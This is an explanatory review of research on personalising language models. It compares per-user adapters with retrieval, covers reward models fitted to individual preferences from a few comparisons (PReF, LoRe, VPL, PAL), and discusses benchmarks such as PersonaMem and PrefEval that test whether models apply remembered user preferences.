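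On average, retrieval improved the scores by 14.92%, adapters by 1.07%, and the two together by 15.98%. Citation accuracy was 50.2% without personalisation, 50.6% with the best adapter and 67.2% with retrieval. The retrieval results come from a trained system that picks a retriever for each request, but plain BM25 also beat the best adapter on five of the seven tasks.

The citation adapters were unlikely to help, because they were trained to write abstracts for the user's paper titles and then tested on choosing between two references. Adapters helped most on email subject lines. Salemi and Zamani suggest that this is because the emails are private, so the model's original training data contained nothing like them.

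In five of the seven tasks, users with more records were more likely to benefit from an adapter. Across all tasks, they were less likely to benefit from retrieval, perhaps because the right record is harder to find in a large history. This analysis counted only whether a user's result got better or worse, not by how much, and people with long histories may differ in other ways. Scholarly titles were one exception to the pattern for adapters. In 17 of 18 cases where the adapter did harm on that task, the user was not the main author of most of the papers in their history, so the adapter had presumably learned from their co-authors' writing.

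The original OPPU study and the Pieces study, both from earlier in 2024, fit the finding that adapters need long histories. Both tested OPPU on a Llama-2-7B model that had already learned the task. In the original study, which used the most active users, the OPPU adapter alone did better than one retrieved record on four of six tasks. In the Pieces study, which picked its 100 test users at random, it did better on only two.

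Later results are more favourable to adapters but harder to interpret. In the hypernetwork study, OPPU beat retrieval on classification by 56.8% to 50.7% and tied with it on writing, but the model with retrieval had no training on the tasks. *PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OPPU beat retrieval by a wide margin on ROUGE-1 in five writing tasks, but its retrieval scores are so close to those of the untrained model that the model with retrieval probably had no task training there either. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, OPPU did better on three of six tasks, and retrieval with four records did better on the other three.

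If a system can use only one method, retrieval is probably the better choice for someone with an ordinary history. For heavy users, an adapter may do as well or better, and combining the two often improves results a little. All of this evidence comes from small models of 4 to 11 billion weights.

### Short histories

The average user in Salemi and Zamani's tweet data had written only 16 earlier tweets. A few hundred tokens is very little data for setting four million weights, so an adapter may memorise the tweets instead of learning anything that applies to new ones. To limit this, OPPU trains on each history only two or three times, in small steps and with a penalty on large weights.

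PLUME gives each user less freedom. It trains one pair of matrices, A and B, on everybody's data, and inserts a small square matrix C(u) between them:

ΔW(u) = B C(u) A + b(u)a(u).

At rank 64, C(u) has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. It can only strengthen, weaken or mix patterns that the model has learned from the whole population. The last term is a very small personal adapter for anything the shared patterns don't cover. PLUME matched OPPU on most measures, and a more compact version scored slightly higher than OPPU on headlines (ROUGE-1 of 0.243 against 0.238).

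Li and colleagues say that PLUME cuts the weights per user by more than 95%. But they compare it with a version of OPPU that has 168 million weights per user, 40 times as many as the original. Their version is larger because they set the rank at 64 and adapted more matrices. The most compact version of PLUME has 3.7 million weights per user, 12% fewer than the original OPPU. The evidence for overfitting is mixed. On abstracts, PLUME's personal adapter worked best at rank 4 and got worse at higher ranks, as one would expect from overfitting. But OPPU got worse when Li and colleagues lowered its rank.

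For a user with very few records, it may be safest to train no personal weights at first. TAP-PER can set the user's own eight vectors to zero and rely on the ones it calculates from the available history. For users outside its training data, this raised accuracy on movie tags from 60.7% to 62.7%. Cao and colleagues found that updating a user's vectors from only one or two examples could be unstable. For a user with no history, their system is the unpersonalised model.

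### Updating, deleting and keeping an adapter at home

When Ingrid's knee heals, a retrieval system only has to store her new message, but OPPU has to train again and has no way to choose between conflicting old and new records. Newer systems update faster. A hypernetwork can turn a revised profile into a new adapter in about half a second. For a history of 200 headlines, Cao and colleagues measured an update time of 76 seconds for OPPU, 19 for TAP-PER and under 5 for Pieces. In their simulation of feedback arriving over time, updating only the user's own vectors worked well for scholarly titles, where histories were long, but helped little with movie tags.

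A more basic difficulty is that an adapter, like a user embedding, works only with the model it was trained on. A company that replaces the model has to retrain every adapter, so it must keep the users' histories.

A company can easily remove everything about a user by deleting their history and adapter, provided that the base model's shared training used none of their data. Removing a single fact is much harder. If Ingrid deletes her request for a vegetarian menu, a retriever can no longer find it, but an adapter trained on it may still favour recipes without meat. The reliable fix is to train a new adapter without that record. Sharing makes deletion harder still, because if a sharer withdraws from Pieces, the system has to reassemble every adapter that uses one of that person's pieces.

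An adapter may also reveal the text it learned from. *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* describes attacks that try to extract training data from three language models. Parameter-efficient methods carried a lower privacy risk than ordinary fine-tuning, but some design choices unexpectedly increased memorisation. Cao and colleagues recommend treating even their compact vectors as sensitive data by encrypting them, limiting how long a company keeps them, and letting users inspect and delete them.

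Tan and colleagues present ownership as one of OPPU's main attractions, since users could keep their adapters to themselves. An 8.4 MB adapter fits easily on a phone, but the model it modifies is harder to fit because its seven billion weights take about 14 GB at 16 bits. If the model runs on a company's server instead, the user has to upload the adapter or let the company store it.

Salemi and Zamani's later paper, *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026), still describes retrieval as the state of the art. It divides the work differently, with a large model on a server drafting a few tokens at a time from the request alone. A small model on the user's device, which can search the private history, checks each token and replaces any to which it assigns a much lower probability than its own first choice.

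Suppose the gardener with a dog and a dislike of chemicals asks about moss, and the server drafts "Apply a chemical". The small model might give "chemical" a probability of 0.02 and "natural" 0.40. The ratio is 0.05, which is below a threshold of 0.1, so the device would replace "chemical" with "natural" and send the corrected text back for the server to continue.

On LaMP-QA, this reached 90.3% to 95.7% of the score the large model achieved with full access to the private records. The device generated only about 9% of the tokens. The server still receives the request and the corrections, and a series of them may suggest that the gardener has a pet. In simulated attacks, the method leaked 1.5% to 3.5% more than sending the request alone.

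## PReF and LoRe: learning a user's preferences from a few comparisons

The most direct way to find out which answers Ingrid likes is to show her two answers to the same request and ask which she prefers. Developers already collect such choices for preference fine-tuning, but they usually pool them to train one reward model for everybody. PReF and LoRe, two methods from spring 2025, keep track of who made each choice. They learn a small set of tastes from many people's choices, and then need only a few comparisons from a new user to estimate how much that user shares each one.

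### Why a pooled reward model averages disagreement away

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer y to a request x a score, the reward r(x, y), and sets the probability that someone prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ at

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ).

Bayesian Personalised Ranking uses the same function σ to compare a watched film with an unwatched one. An option whose reward is 1 higher than the other's has a 0.73 probability of being chosen. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

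The formula has no term for the user, so it treats all disagreement as noise. Suppose half of the users always prefer detailed answers and the other half always prefer concise ones. The pooled model fits their choices best by giving both kinds of answer the same reward. It then predicts a 50% chance that any user will choose the detailed answer, although each user's choice is perfectly predictable. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a similar example. They also note that a majority with a weak preference can outweigh a minority that the outcome would seriously harm, because a comparison records which answer someone chose but not how much it mattered to them.

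The average also depends on who judged the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the result of pooling depends on how developers sampled the comparisons and which loss they minimised, so it is not a neutral "human preference". In a simple pool, someone who judged 200 pairs counts ten times as much as someone who judged 20.

### A weighted sum of shared rewards

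PReF and LoRe give each user a reward of their own, built from parts that all users share:

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) φ₁(x, y) + … + w_J(u) φ_J(x, y) = w(u)·φ(x, y).

Each base function φ scores an answer on one quality, such as brevity. The weights w(u) measure how much user u cares about each quality, and they form a short user embedding. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *LoRe* that this is matrix factorisation with answers in place of films.

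| Film ratings | Choices between answers |
|---|---|
| User's vector p(u) | User's weights w(u) |
| Film's vector q(i), learned separately for each film | Answer's scores φ(x, y), computed from the text |
| Dot product p(u)·q(i) | Reward w(u)·φ(x, y) |
| Average μ and user bias b(u) | None, since they would cancel out in a comparison |
| Film bias b(i) | No separate term, but a base function that everyone values can replace it |
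| Squared error in stars | −ln of the probability given to the recorded choice |

Netflix had few enough films to learn a vector for each. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token answers, and hardly any will occur twice. A neural network therefore computes the vector φ(x, y) from the text of the request and the answer. This removes the cold start for new answers, but new users still have to provide some comparisons.

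Suppose Ingrid and a user called Tomas both ask how to descale a kettle. One answer explains the chemistry, and the other only lists the steps. Two base functions score the answers on explanation and brevity. The first answer scores 1 higher on explanation and 1 lower on brevity, so the answers differ by (1, −1). Tomas has weights (0.8, 0.3), so his reward difference is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and he prefers the first answer with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. For Ingrid, with weights (0.2, 0.9), the difference is −0.7 and the probability is 0.33. Averaging their weights gives (0.5, 0.6), a difference of −0.1 and a probability of 0.48. A pooled model trained on equal numbers of choices from both would predict about the same probability, which is of little use for either of them.

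### How PReF learns the base functions

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. An entry is 1 if the user chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. If each entry were instead the true probability P that the user chooses the first answer, the problem would be ordinary matrix factorisation, because ln( P / (1 − P) ) turns 0.62 and 0.33 back into the differences 0.5 and −0.7. But the table contains only single choices, and most entries may be missing.

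PReF therefore works in two stages. It begins with a singular value decomposition, a standard method that breaks a table into simple patterns, ordered by how much of the table each one accounts for. PReF keeps the strongest six or eight. They provide initial weights for the users and initial scores for the pairs, and PReF trains the network to reproduce these scores from the text. It then adjusts the network and the users' weights together to maximise

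Σ ln σ( w(u)·d ), where d = φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected),

minus a penalty on large weights. The penalty is needed because doubling all the weights and halving all the scores would leave every prediction unchanged. The starting point matters because the network and the weights depend on each other, so training can settle on a poor solution. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random numbers, the results varied much more from run to run.

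### Choosing the next question

For a new user, PReF freezes the network and estimates only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution, so the remaining problem is to ask as few questions as possible. After a random first pair, PReF chooses the pair whose outcome it can predict least reliably from the answers so far. It measures this uncertainty as

√( dᵀ H⁻¹ d ), where H = Σ σ′( w·d_s ) d_s d_sᵀ + βI.

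Here d is the difference between the two candidate answers, and the sum runs over the pairs the user has already judged. The derivative σ′ is largest for pairs where the model predicts that the user is about equally likely to prefer either answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. H grows in the directions that earlier questions have covered, which lowers the uncertainty for any pair whose answers differ in the same way.

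Suppose the first question is about the kettle, β is 1, and Ingrid chooses the list of steps. The best estimate of her weights is then (−0.34, 0.34). This implies that she dislikes explanation, when in fact she likes it, but less than brevity. Another pair that differs by (1, −1) has an uncertainty of 1.18. A pair that differs by (1, 1), where one answer is both shorter and better explained than the other, has an uncertainty of 1.41, so PReF would ask about that pair next. If Ingrid prefers the shorter, better-explained answer, the estimate becomes (0, 0.67), which is already fairly close to her true weights of (0.2, 0.9).

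Shenfeld and colleagues found in tests that 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. They conclude that 10 to 20 answers are enough to estimate a user's weights. A separate reward model for each user needed over 500 comparisons to perform well.

### Steering the answer

PReF now has a reward for Ingrid, but the language model still has to write answers that score well on it. Inference-time steering achieves this without changing the model's weights. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the system shows the one with the highest reward for Ingrid. Other methods adjust the probability of each next token to favour continuations likely to earn a higher reward. Shenfeld and colleagues used both approaches, depending on the model.

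Best-of-N works only if the reward model selects the right candidate. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tested this on nine datasets, including tasks from LaMP and LaMP-QA. When they chose the candidate that shared the most words with the user's actual text, scores kept rising as the number of candidates grew. When they used general reward models to choose, scores stopped improving almost immediately, even with the best of the four models. The language model was already writing suitable candidates that ordinary reward models did not select.

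The study's own ranker has 1 to 30 million weights and reuses numbers the language model computed while writing. It beat the general reward models, which have about eight billion weights, on all nine datasets. It can also guide a single answer by favouring certain tokens whenever the model is unsure what to write next, which takes less computation but achieves only part of the improvement. All these results measure similarity to the user's own text, so the study tests imitation more than preference.

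### What the test with real users found

Most of PReF's evidence comes from simulated users. The Attributes dataset contains 84 of them, each with two traits such as "concise" and "humorous". PReF scored 83% after ten answers from each user and 85% after twenty. Two alternatives, variational preference learning and PAL, scored 80% and 61% after twenty. The paper describes these scores inconsistently, as win rates over unpersonalised responses in one place and as a measure of how well each method ranks pairs in another.

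Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, although their breakdown of the results covers only 25. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was personalised. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer in 67% of cases (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

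The volunteers judged answers meant for them, which is rare in this field and makes the result more valuable than most. But they were all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and technology at Harvard and MIT, and every answer was one short paragraph. The base functions came from the simulated users in Attributes, so they covered little besides tone and length. Some volunteers chose the personalised answer almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

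The study also lacked an important comparison with revisions chosen for the average volunteer. PReF could not change GPT-4o, so GPT-4o revised its default answer in many styles, and PReF chose the revision with the highest reward for each volunteer. The default answer it was compared with was unrevised, so some of the 67% may reflect a style that most of the volunteers liked. The missing comparison would have shown how much.

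### LoRe, variational preference learning and PAL

LoRe uses a pretrained reward model to turn each answer into 4,096 numbers, which a single matrix converts into the base rewards. During training, LoRe learns the matrix and the users' weights together. It averages the loss within each user first, so that people who judged many pairs do not dominate. For a new user, LoRe freezes the matrix and fits only that user's weights to the available comparisons.

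Unlike PReF, LoRe requires the weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, which makes each user a mixture of the base rewards. If we divide Tomas's and Ingrid's weights by their sum of 1.1, the probabilities barely change, to 0.61 and 0.35. The restriction prevents extreme weights, but it also means that LoRe can't represent a user's dislike of something by giving a base function a negative weight. If some users enjoy jokes and others dislike them, LoRe needs one base function that rewards jokes and another that penalises them. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) confirmed this on simulated users with opposing tastes. With one base function, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, while a version that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe needed a second base function to match that accuracy.

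Variational preference learning (VPL), the method of Poddar and colleagues, does not fit weights for a new user. An encoder, which is another neural network, reads the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector z. The reward r(x, y, z) can depend on z in any way, so it need not be a weighted sum. Training maximises

E[ ln P(choices given z) ] − KL( q(z given comparisons) ‖ p(z) ).

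The first part rewards values of z that explain the user's choices. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q has moved from a standard starting distribution p, and keeps the encoder from being overconfident after only a few comparisons. The remaining spread in q shows what is still uncertain about the user, which VPL can use to choose informative questions. However, extra comparisons help VPL little. In the PReF study, it scored 80% after both 10 and 20 answers.

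PAL, by Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), represents the user as an ideal point a, in the same space as the answers, and predicts that the user will prefer the answer closer to it:

P(y₁ over y₂) = h( ‖f(x, y₂) − f(a)‖² − ‖f(x, y₁) − f(a)‖² ).

Here f is a learned transformation and h is an increasing function such as σ. Political scientists have long used ideal points to describe people with different preferences, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes. Ideal points work well when someone prefers a medium amount of something. Ingrid may find one step too few and twenty too many, but a weighted sum with "number of steps" as a base function either always rises or always falls as steps are added. PAL makes each ideal point a mixture of a few prototypes shared by all users, so a new user again needs only a few weights.

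The table shows how well these methods predicted the choices of people who were not in the training data. The results come from Bose and colleagues and from a later comparison in *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The starting model is the pretrained reward model without further training. In the Reddit data, hired workers chose between summaries of posts. PRISM contains ratings by 1,500 people from 75 countries, and Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare chatbots.

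| Data | Study | Starting model | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated users | Bose and colleagues | 76.1% | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries | Bose and colleagues | 57.3% | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | Bose and colleagues | 57.3% | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |
| Reddit summaries | Xu and colleagues | 64.6% | 64.3% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 68.4% |
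| Chatbot Arena | Xu and colleagues | 76.9% | 78.1% | 61.9% | 58.4% | 78.4% |

LoRe came first in every row, but its lead over the pooled model ranges from 10 percentage points on PRISM to 0.3 on Chatbot Arena. VPL and PAL did badly in the later comparison partly because Xu and colleagues kept the small, old language models that came with the released code.

The result on PRISM is surprising because LoRe had only about four comparisons for each new user. Four choices between two answers can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user. Eldagla and colleagues found a likely explanation in LoRe's released code. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation alone. Correcting this error reduced LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the starting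 model. LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues that the error had affected the published results, so the figures from Bose and colleagues are not reliable evidence for the method.

### What the weighted sum assumes

A few comparisons are enough only if a few numbers can describe a person's tastes. PReF's results on PRISM seem to support this assumption, since they hardly improved beyond six base functions. However, PReF's method requires different people to judge the same pair of responses, and no two people in PRISM had done so. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the participants' choices. Describing the participants' real preferences may take more than six base functions.

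The simulated users in PersonalLLM are even less informative. PersonalLLM defines each one as a random mixture of ten existing reward models. LoRe assumes exactly this structure, so a good result shows that LoRe can recover it, but not that real people's preferences have it.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that sharing base functions reduces the data needed from each person. Their proof assumes that every user's true reward is a weighted sum of the same functions, and that the training users are varied enough to cover every dimension of taste. If nobody in the training data cares about, say, religious sensitivity, the system may have no base function for it, and asking a new user more questions will not supply one. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues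 (2025) loosen the first assumption by giving each user's reward model its own adapter, made of two matrices, one of which all users share. On Reddit summaries, this method was 74.65% accurate, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method.

The user's weights also stay the same across requests. Ingrid may want only the steps for descaling a kettle but a full explanation of a new medicine. The base functions can take the request into account, so "brevity" could count for less in medical answers, but this change would apply to every user. The system needs separate base functions for the two topics to represent people who want similar answers about kettles but different ones about medicine, and it needs to ask more questions to estimate the extra weights. One version of PAL lets the ideal point vary with the request, but each user's mixture of prototypes remains fixed.

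The training data must contain real disagreement between the people who compare answers. Developers often give these people detailed rules for choosing, which makes their choices more consistent. Chen and colleagues argue that such rules remove the differences a personalised model is supposed to learn.

### Tests of personalised reward models in 2026

The most informative recent test is the study by Eldagla and colleagues, from November 2026, because it separates what people share from what distinguishes them. It splits each user's weights into two parts:

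w(u) = w̄ + δ(u).

The first part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and δ(u) is each user's deviation from it. After training, the researchers set every δ(u) to zero and measured how much accuracy changed. This is a stricter test than comparing a personalised method with a separate pooled model, since the two may differ in many other ways.

The study used 200 users from Community Alignment, a dataset of individual choices by people in five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The full model predicted about 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for the starting model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the whole improvement came from the shared part. Personal weights did not help even for users with more than 250 comparisons. For 60 new users, five comparisons lowered accuracy from 66.6% to 65.4%, and fifty lowered it to 66.1%.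 The study found no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

To check that the method could detect personal differences if they existed, Eldagla and colleagues also altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users had opposite tastes. With 15 comparisons per user, personal weights then predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single set of weights. The method can therefore detect strong differences with as much data as PRISM provides, but it may miss weaker ones. The study also used only one reward model to turn answers into numbers. That model was trained on pooled preferences and may have discarded details on which people disagree.

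Xu and colleagues are more optimistic. Their method, PerSPL, uses the same kind of weights as LoRe but also learns from answers that nobody has judged. It predicts which answers a user would like, keeps the confident predictions and trains on them as if they were real choices. On Chatbot Arena it predicted 81.0% of new users' choices, compared with 78.4% for LoRe. But the comparison includes no pooled method that also learns from unjudged answers, so the extra data may account for much of the gain.

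*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a third test, based on LaMP-QA's lists of what each person wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered the points on the list and one that avoided them, and human annotators checked both. PAL chose the right answer about half the time, no better than guessing, and VPL chose it 58% to 67% of the time, depending on the topic. A general reward model of similar size reached 67% to 72% without any information about the user, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash itself, reached 75.9%. The dataset has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt VPL and PAL to a setting they weren't designed for. The annotators also rated the rejected answers somewhat lower for general helpfulness, which would help a model that ignored the user.

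These results are hard to reconcile with the 67% win rate among PReF's volunteers, but the two kinds of test used different kinds of answers. The volunteers saw revisions by GPT-4o in deliberately contrasting styles. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and may differ more in general quality, on which people mostly agree. A few comparisons may therefore be enough to choose between styles that a system can already produce, even if they add little to predicting which of two ordinary chatbot answers someone will prefer.

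## PersonaMem: testing whether a model applies what it was told

A reward model chooses between existing answers, but Ingrid's assistant has to write one when she opens a new chat. She will expect it to remember that she asked for "just the steps" in April. LaMP can't test this, because it checks whether a model can reproduce something a person wrote, and Ingrid never wrote the answer she wants. Chatbots do have long records of conversations, in which people state some preferences, imply others and change their minds. Since 2025, researchers have built benchmarks from such conversations by adding a new request at the end and checking whether the model's answer fits what the user revealed earlier.

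Most of these benchmarks use invented users, because real conversations are private and don't come with a list of the user's true preferences. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, the first of a series of three, in April 2025.

### How PersonaMem invents a user

The language model GPT-4o does most of the work, in four steps:

1. It takes a description of a person, one to three sentences long, from a public collection and adds demographic details and a timeline of life events.
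2. For each topic, such as food, travel or therapy, it writes a separate history of dated events, initial preferences, changes in those preferences and the reasons for the changes.
3. It cuts the timeline into segments and expands each into a conversation of 15 to 30 turns. Before writing a turn it has to cite the event behind it, and afterwards it checks for events it left out.
4. Software puts the conversations in order of date and inserts short exchanges about programming or general knowledge that reveal nothing about the user.

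A complete history has 10, 20 or 60 conversations, which come to roughly 32,000, 128,000 or a million tokens respectively. Conversations on different topics can alternate in many valid orders, so 20 personas were enough for more than 180 histories and about 6,000 questions. Because GPT-4o writes the preferences before the conversations, the correct answer for any date follows from the timeline.

In one example, a user says they love Italian food. In a later conversation, they report a gluten allergy that has made them switch to other dishes. Later still, they mention that they ate at an Italian restaurant the day before. The correct reply asks about the allergy and guesses that the restaurant had gluten-free pizza. The three wrong replies sound reasonable but rely on outdated or irrelevant information. One might recommend a pasta dish for the next visit.

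In the main test, the model sees all four replies in random order and picks one, so guessing scores 25%. A smaller test shows the model one reply r at a time and measures how probable the model finds it:

score(r) = (1/T) Σ log P( token t | history, request, earlier tokens of r ).

The reply with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by the number of tokens T keeps length alone from lowering a reply's score. This method is closer to what a chatbot does, since a chatbot isn't given a list of candidate answers, but it requires token probabilities that most commercial models don't provide.

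Three annotators also checked 90 of the questions. They rated 97.8% of the official answers correct, but judged only 90% to be the best of the four options. A model with perfect judgement might therefore score about 90%.

The first results now belong to history. They cover 15 models with histories of up to 20 conversations.

| What the question requires | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall why a preference changed | 72% | 84% |
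| Trace how a preference changed | 62% | 73% |
| Recall a fact the user shared | 46% | 65% |
| Recognise the latest preference | 43% | 59% |
| Recommend something that fits the current preference | 43% | 57% |
| Apply a known preference in a new area | 36% | 54% |
| Suggest something the user hasn't mentioned | 18% | 28% |
| All questions | 43% | 52% |

GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash tied for first place on PersonaMem. Most models could explain why someone had given up Italian food, but they often failed to use that information when answering the next request. On average, the models did worse than guessing when asked for new suggestions, probably because a reply that repeats something from the user's history looks more personal, even when the user has asked for something new.

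The models were also less accurate when the user had last mentioned the preference longer ago. They averaged 74% when the last mention was one conversation earlier and about 36% when it was ten to twelve conversations earlier. In a separate test with GPT-4o and its smaller version, retrieving the five messages most similar to the request improved accuracy. This mostly worked better than Mem0, a commercial memory product that extracts facts from the conversations in advance.

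Researchers were still using PersonaMem a year later. For the longer histories, *PersonaVLM* (2026) used only 1,362 of the 2,728 questions, covering half of the personas, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

### Recall, inference and use

Suppose Ingrid asks in December how to clean an oven. The model has to find her April message asking for short answers, which is recall. If she had never stated that preference, the model would have to work it out from her reactions to long answers, which is inference. In either case, it then has to write a short answer without a reminder, which is use. A long answer doesn't show which of these steps failed, and neither does a wrong choice among four replies.

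PrefEval is the best of these tests for isolating whether a model applies what it was told. Zhao, Hong and colleagues published it in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), two months before PersonaMem. It has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request on 20 everyday topics, which the researchers curated by hand with help from language models. Each preference comes in three forms, one stated and two implied, for 3,000 pairs in total. An ordinary answer to the request would violate the preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz later asks what to do in New Orleans. Between the preference and the request, the researchers inserted up to 100,000 tokens of other people's real conversations with chatbots.

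When users stated a preference and made a relevant request only ten turns later, most models followed the preference less than 10% of the time. Zhao and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt that reminded the model to consider the user's preferences but did not restate them. The table shows how often three models followed preferences about restaurants.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
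|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, Gemini could find and apply the preference when reminded, but it rarely did so without a reminder. After 300 turns the reminder no longer helped, presumably because Gemini could no longer find the preference. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, could still find it, but didn't do so without the reminder. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may well need less prompting.

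PrefEval also shows that multiple choice greatly overstates how often a model will act on a preference unprompted. When six older models chose from four options after the same ten turns, they scored between 42% and 74%. The options probably serve as a reminder, because they differ in the respect the user cares about. Multiple choice is still useful for ranking systems, since the two kinds of score were correlated (0.73) across models, methods and lengths.

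*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, December 2025) provides the most informative evidence on whether models can infer preferences. It has 1,000 invented users and 5,000 test questions. The users rarely say what they like. For example, a user might ask the chatbot to polish an email that mentions where they eat. OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, scored between 37% and 48%. Cutting the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens by removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference, so finding the evidence was probably not the main difficulty.

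Accuracy depended strongly on the kind of preference. The models averaged 48.9% when a preference matched the stereotype of the user's group and 33.0% when it contradicted the stereotype, which suggests they were inferring preferences partly from demographics. They also confused users with the people around them, like the summary that called Ingrid a vegetarian because of her sister's birthday menu. Accuracy was 42.1% for the user's own preferences and 17.5% when the model had to recognise that a preference belonged to someone else, although the latter figure varied a lot between models.

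*Towards Natural Personalization* (March 2026) introduced RealPref, a benchmark that combines these difficulties in long, more natural conversations. It varies how openly users express a preference and includes new situations in which the model has to apply what it has learned. Many models failed to bring up preferences unprompted when writing free answers, the task closest to ordinary use. Even capable models did markedly worse as the conversations grew longer and the hints subtler, and new situations caused further difficulty.

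### Finding the evidence in a log

People also reveal preferences outside conversations, by what they buy and where they go. *LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on such behaviour, built in August 2026 partly at the Chinese payments company Ant Group. It has 150 users, each with about 950 records over 12 weeks, covering clothing, food, housing and travel. A language model generated the records, guided by anonymised logs from a real service. The 300 requests involve tasks such as booking trains and hotels, and 188 of them need evidence from at least two areas of life.

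GPT-5.1 compares each answer with a generic one and scores it from 1 to 5 on how much of the relevant evidence it covers and how deeply it is personalised. A score of 2 means the answer would have suited anybody. Zhang and colleagues tested 19 models and varied which records each model received.

| Model | No records | All records | 30 retrieved records | Only the relevant records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
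| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.81 | 1.81 | 2.06 | 2.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.13 | 2.56 | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.27 | 3.83 | 3.15 | 4.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.25 | 3.90 | 3.13 | 4.02 |

The difference between the second and fourth columns of scores shows how many points a model loses by having to find the evidence itself. It is 0.56 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.12 for Gemini. The rest of Gemini's shortfall from a perfect 5 must have other causes, such as poor use of the evidence or a scale whose top is hard to reach. Retrieval helped the smallest model, but the two strongest scored lower with it than with the full log, probably because it missed records they would have used. On requests that required combining records from several areas of life, Kimi's score fell from 4.14 to 3.11 when it received evidence from only one of those areas.

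### The latest scores

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which also appeared in August 2026, extends the test from chatbots to a simulated digital life with social media, private messages and a calendar. Besides answering questions, models have to rank posts, reply to friends and decide whether to interrupt the user.

The best of eight setups, Claude Opus 4.8 searching the user's files with the programming tool Claude Code, scored 53.7%. GPT-5.5 scored 53.4% with the whole history in its prompt, which took about 417,000 tokens per request, and 49.4% with a written summary, which took 5,300. HyperHarness scored 58.6 with the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, but that figure may not cover the same tasks. All these scores are close to the 52% of April 2025, but the test has become much harder since then, so models may still have improved.

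The average also combines very different abilities. When a preference had expired, GPT-5.5 scored 79.7% with the written summary but 56.9% with Mem0, which led the model to rely on the outdated preference in about half of its answers. Mem0 retrieves facts that match the topic, but they may no longer be true. Ranking posts was even harder. The model has to put a post the user will soon engage with at the top of a list of 16, and every setup scored between 25% and 35%. Guessing would score about 18% if only that post counts.

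The standard for using what a model knows about a user has also changed. In the first PersonaMem, when a user mentions an Italian restaurant, one correct reply includes the remark that they now prefer Mediterranean food. The third version penalises answers that tell users outright what the system knows about their tastes, so this reply would probably lose points. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests such overuse of personal information and its harms.

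### Can a language model judge for someone else?

All these benchmarks use a language model to judge free answers, and its reliability depends on what information it has about the user. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), Dong, Hu and Collier gave models a short persona and asked which of two options that person would prefer. The models' choices agreed poorly with those of the real people, largely because the personas were too simple to predict much. When the models could also rate their certainty, agreement rose above 80% on the choices they rated as highly certain. On those choices, they did better than other people working from the same information.

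Letting a judge abstain in this way makes its remaining verdicts more accurate, but they then cover only the comparisons it finds easier. Suppose a judge gets 65 of 100 comparisons right. If it abstains on the 60 it finds hardest, it might get 33 of the other 40 right, or 83%. Those 40 are likely to involve users whose tastes are easy to guess from a persona. A personalised system could do well on them and still fail users with unusual preferences, for whom personalisation matters most.

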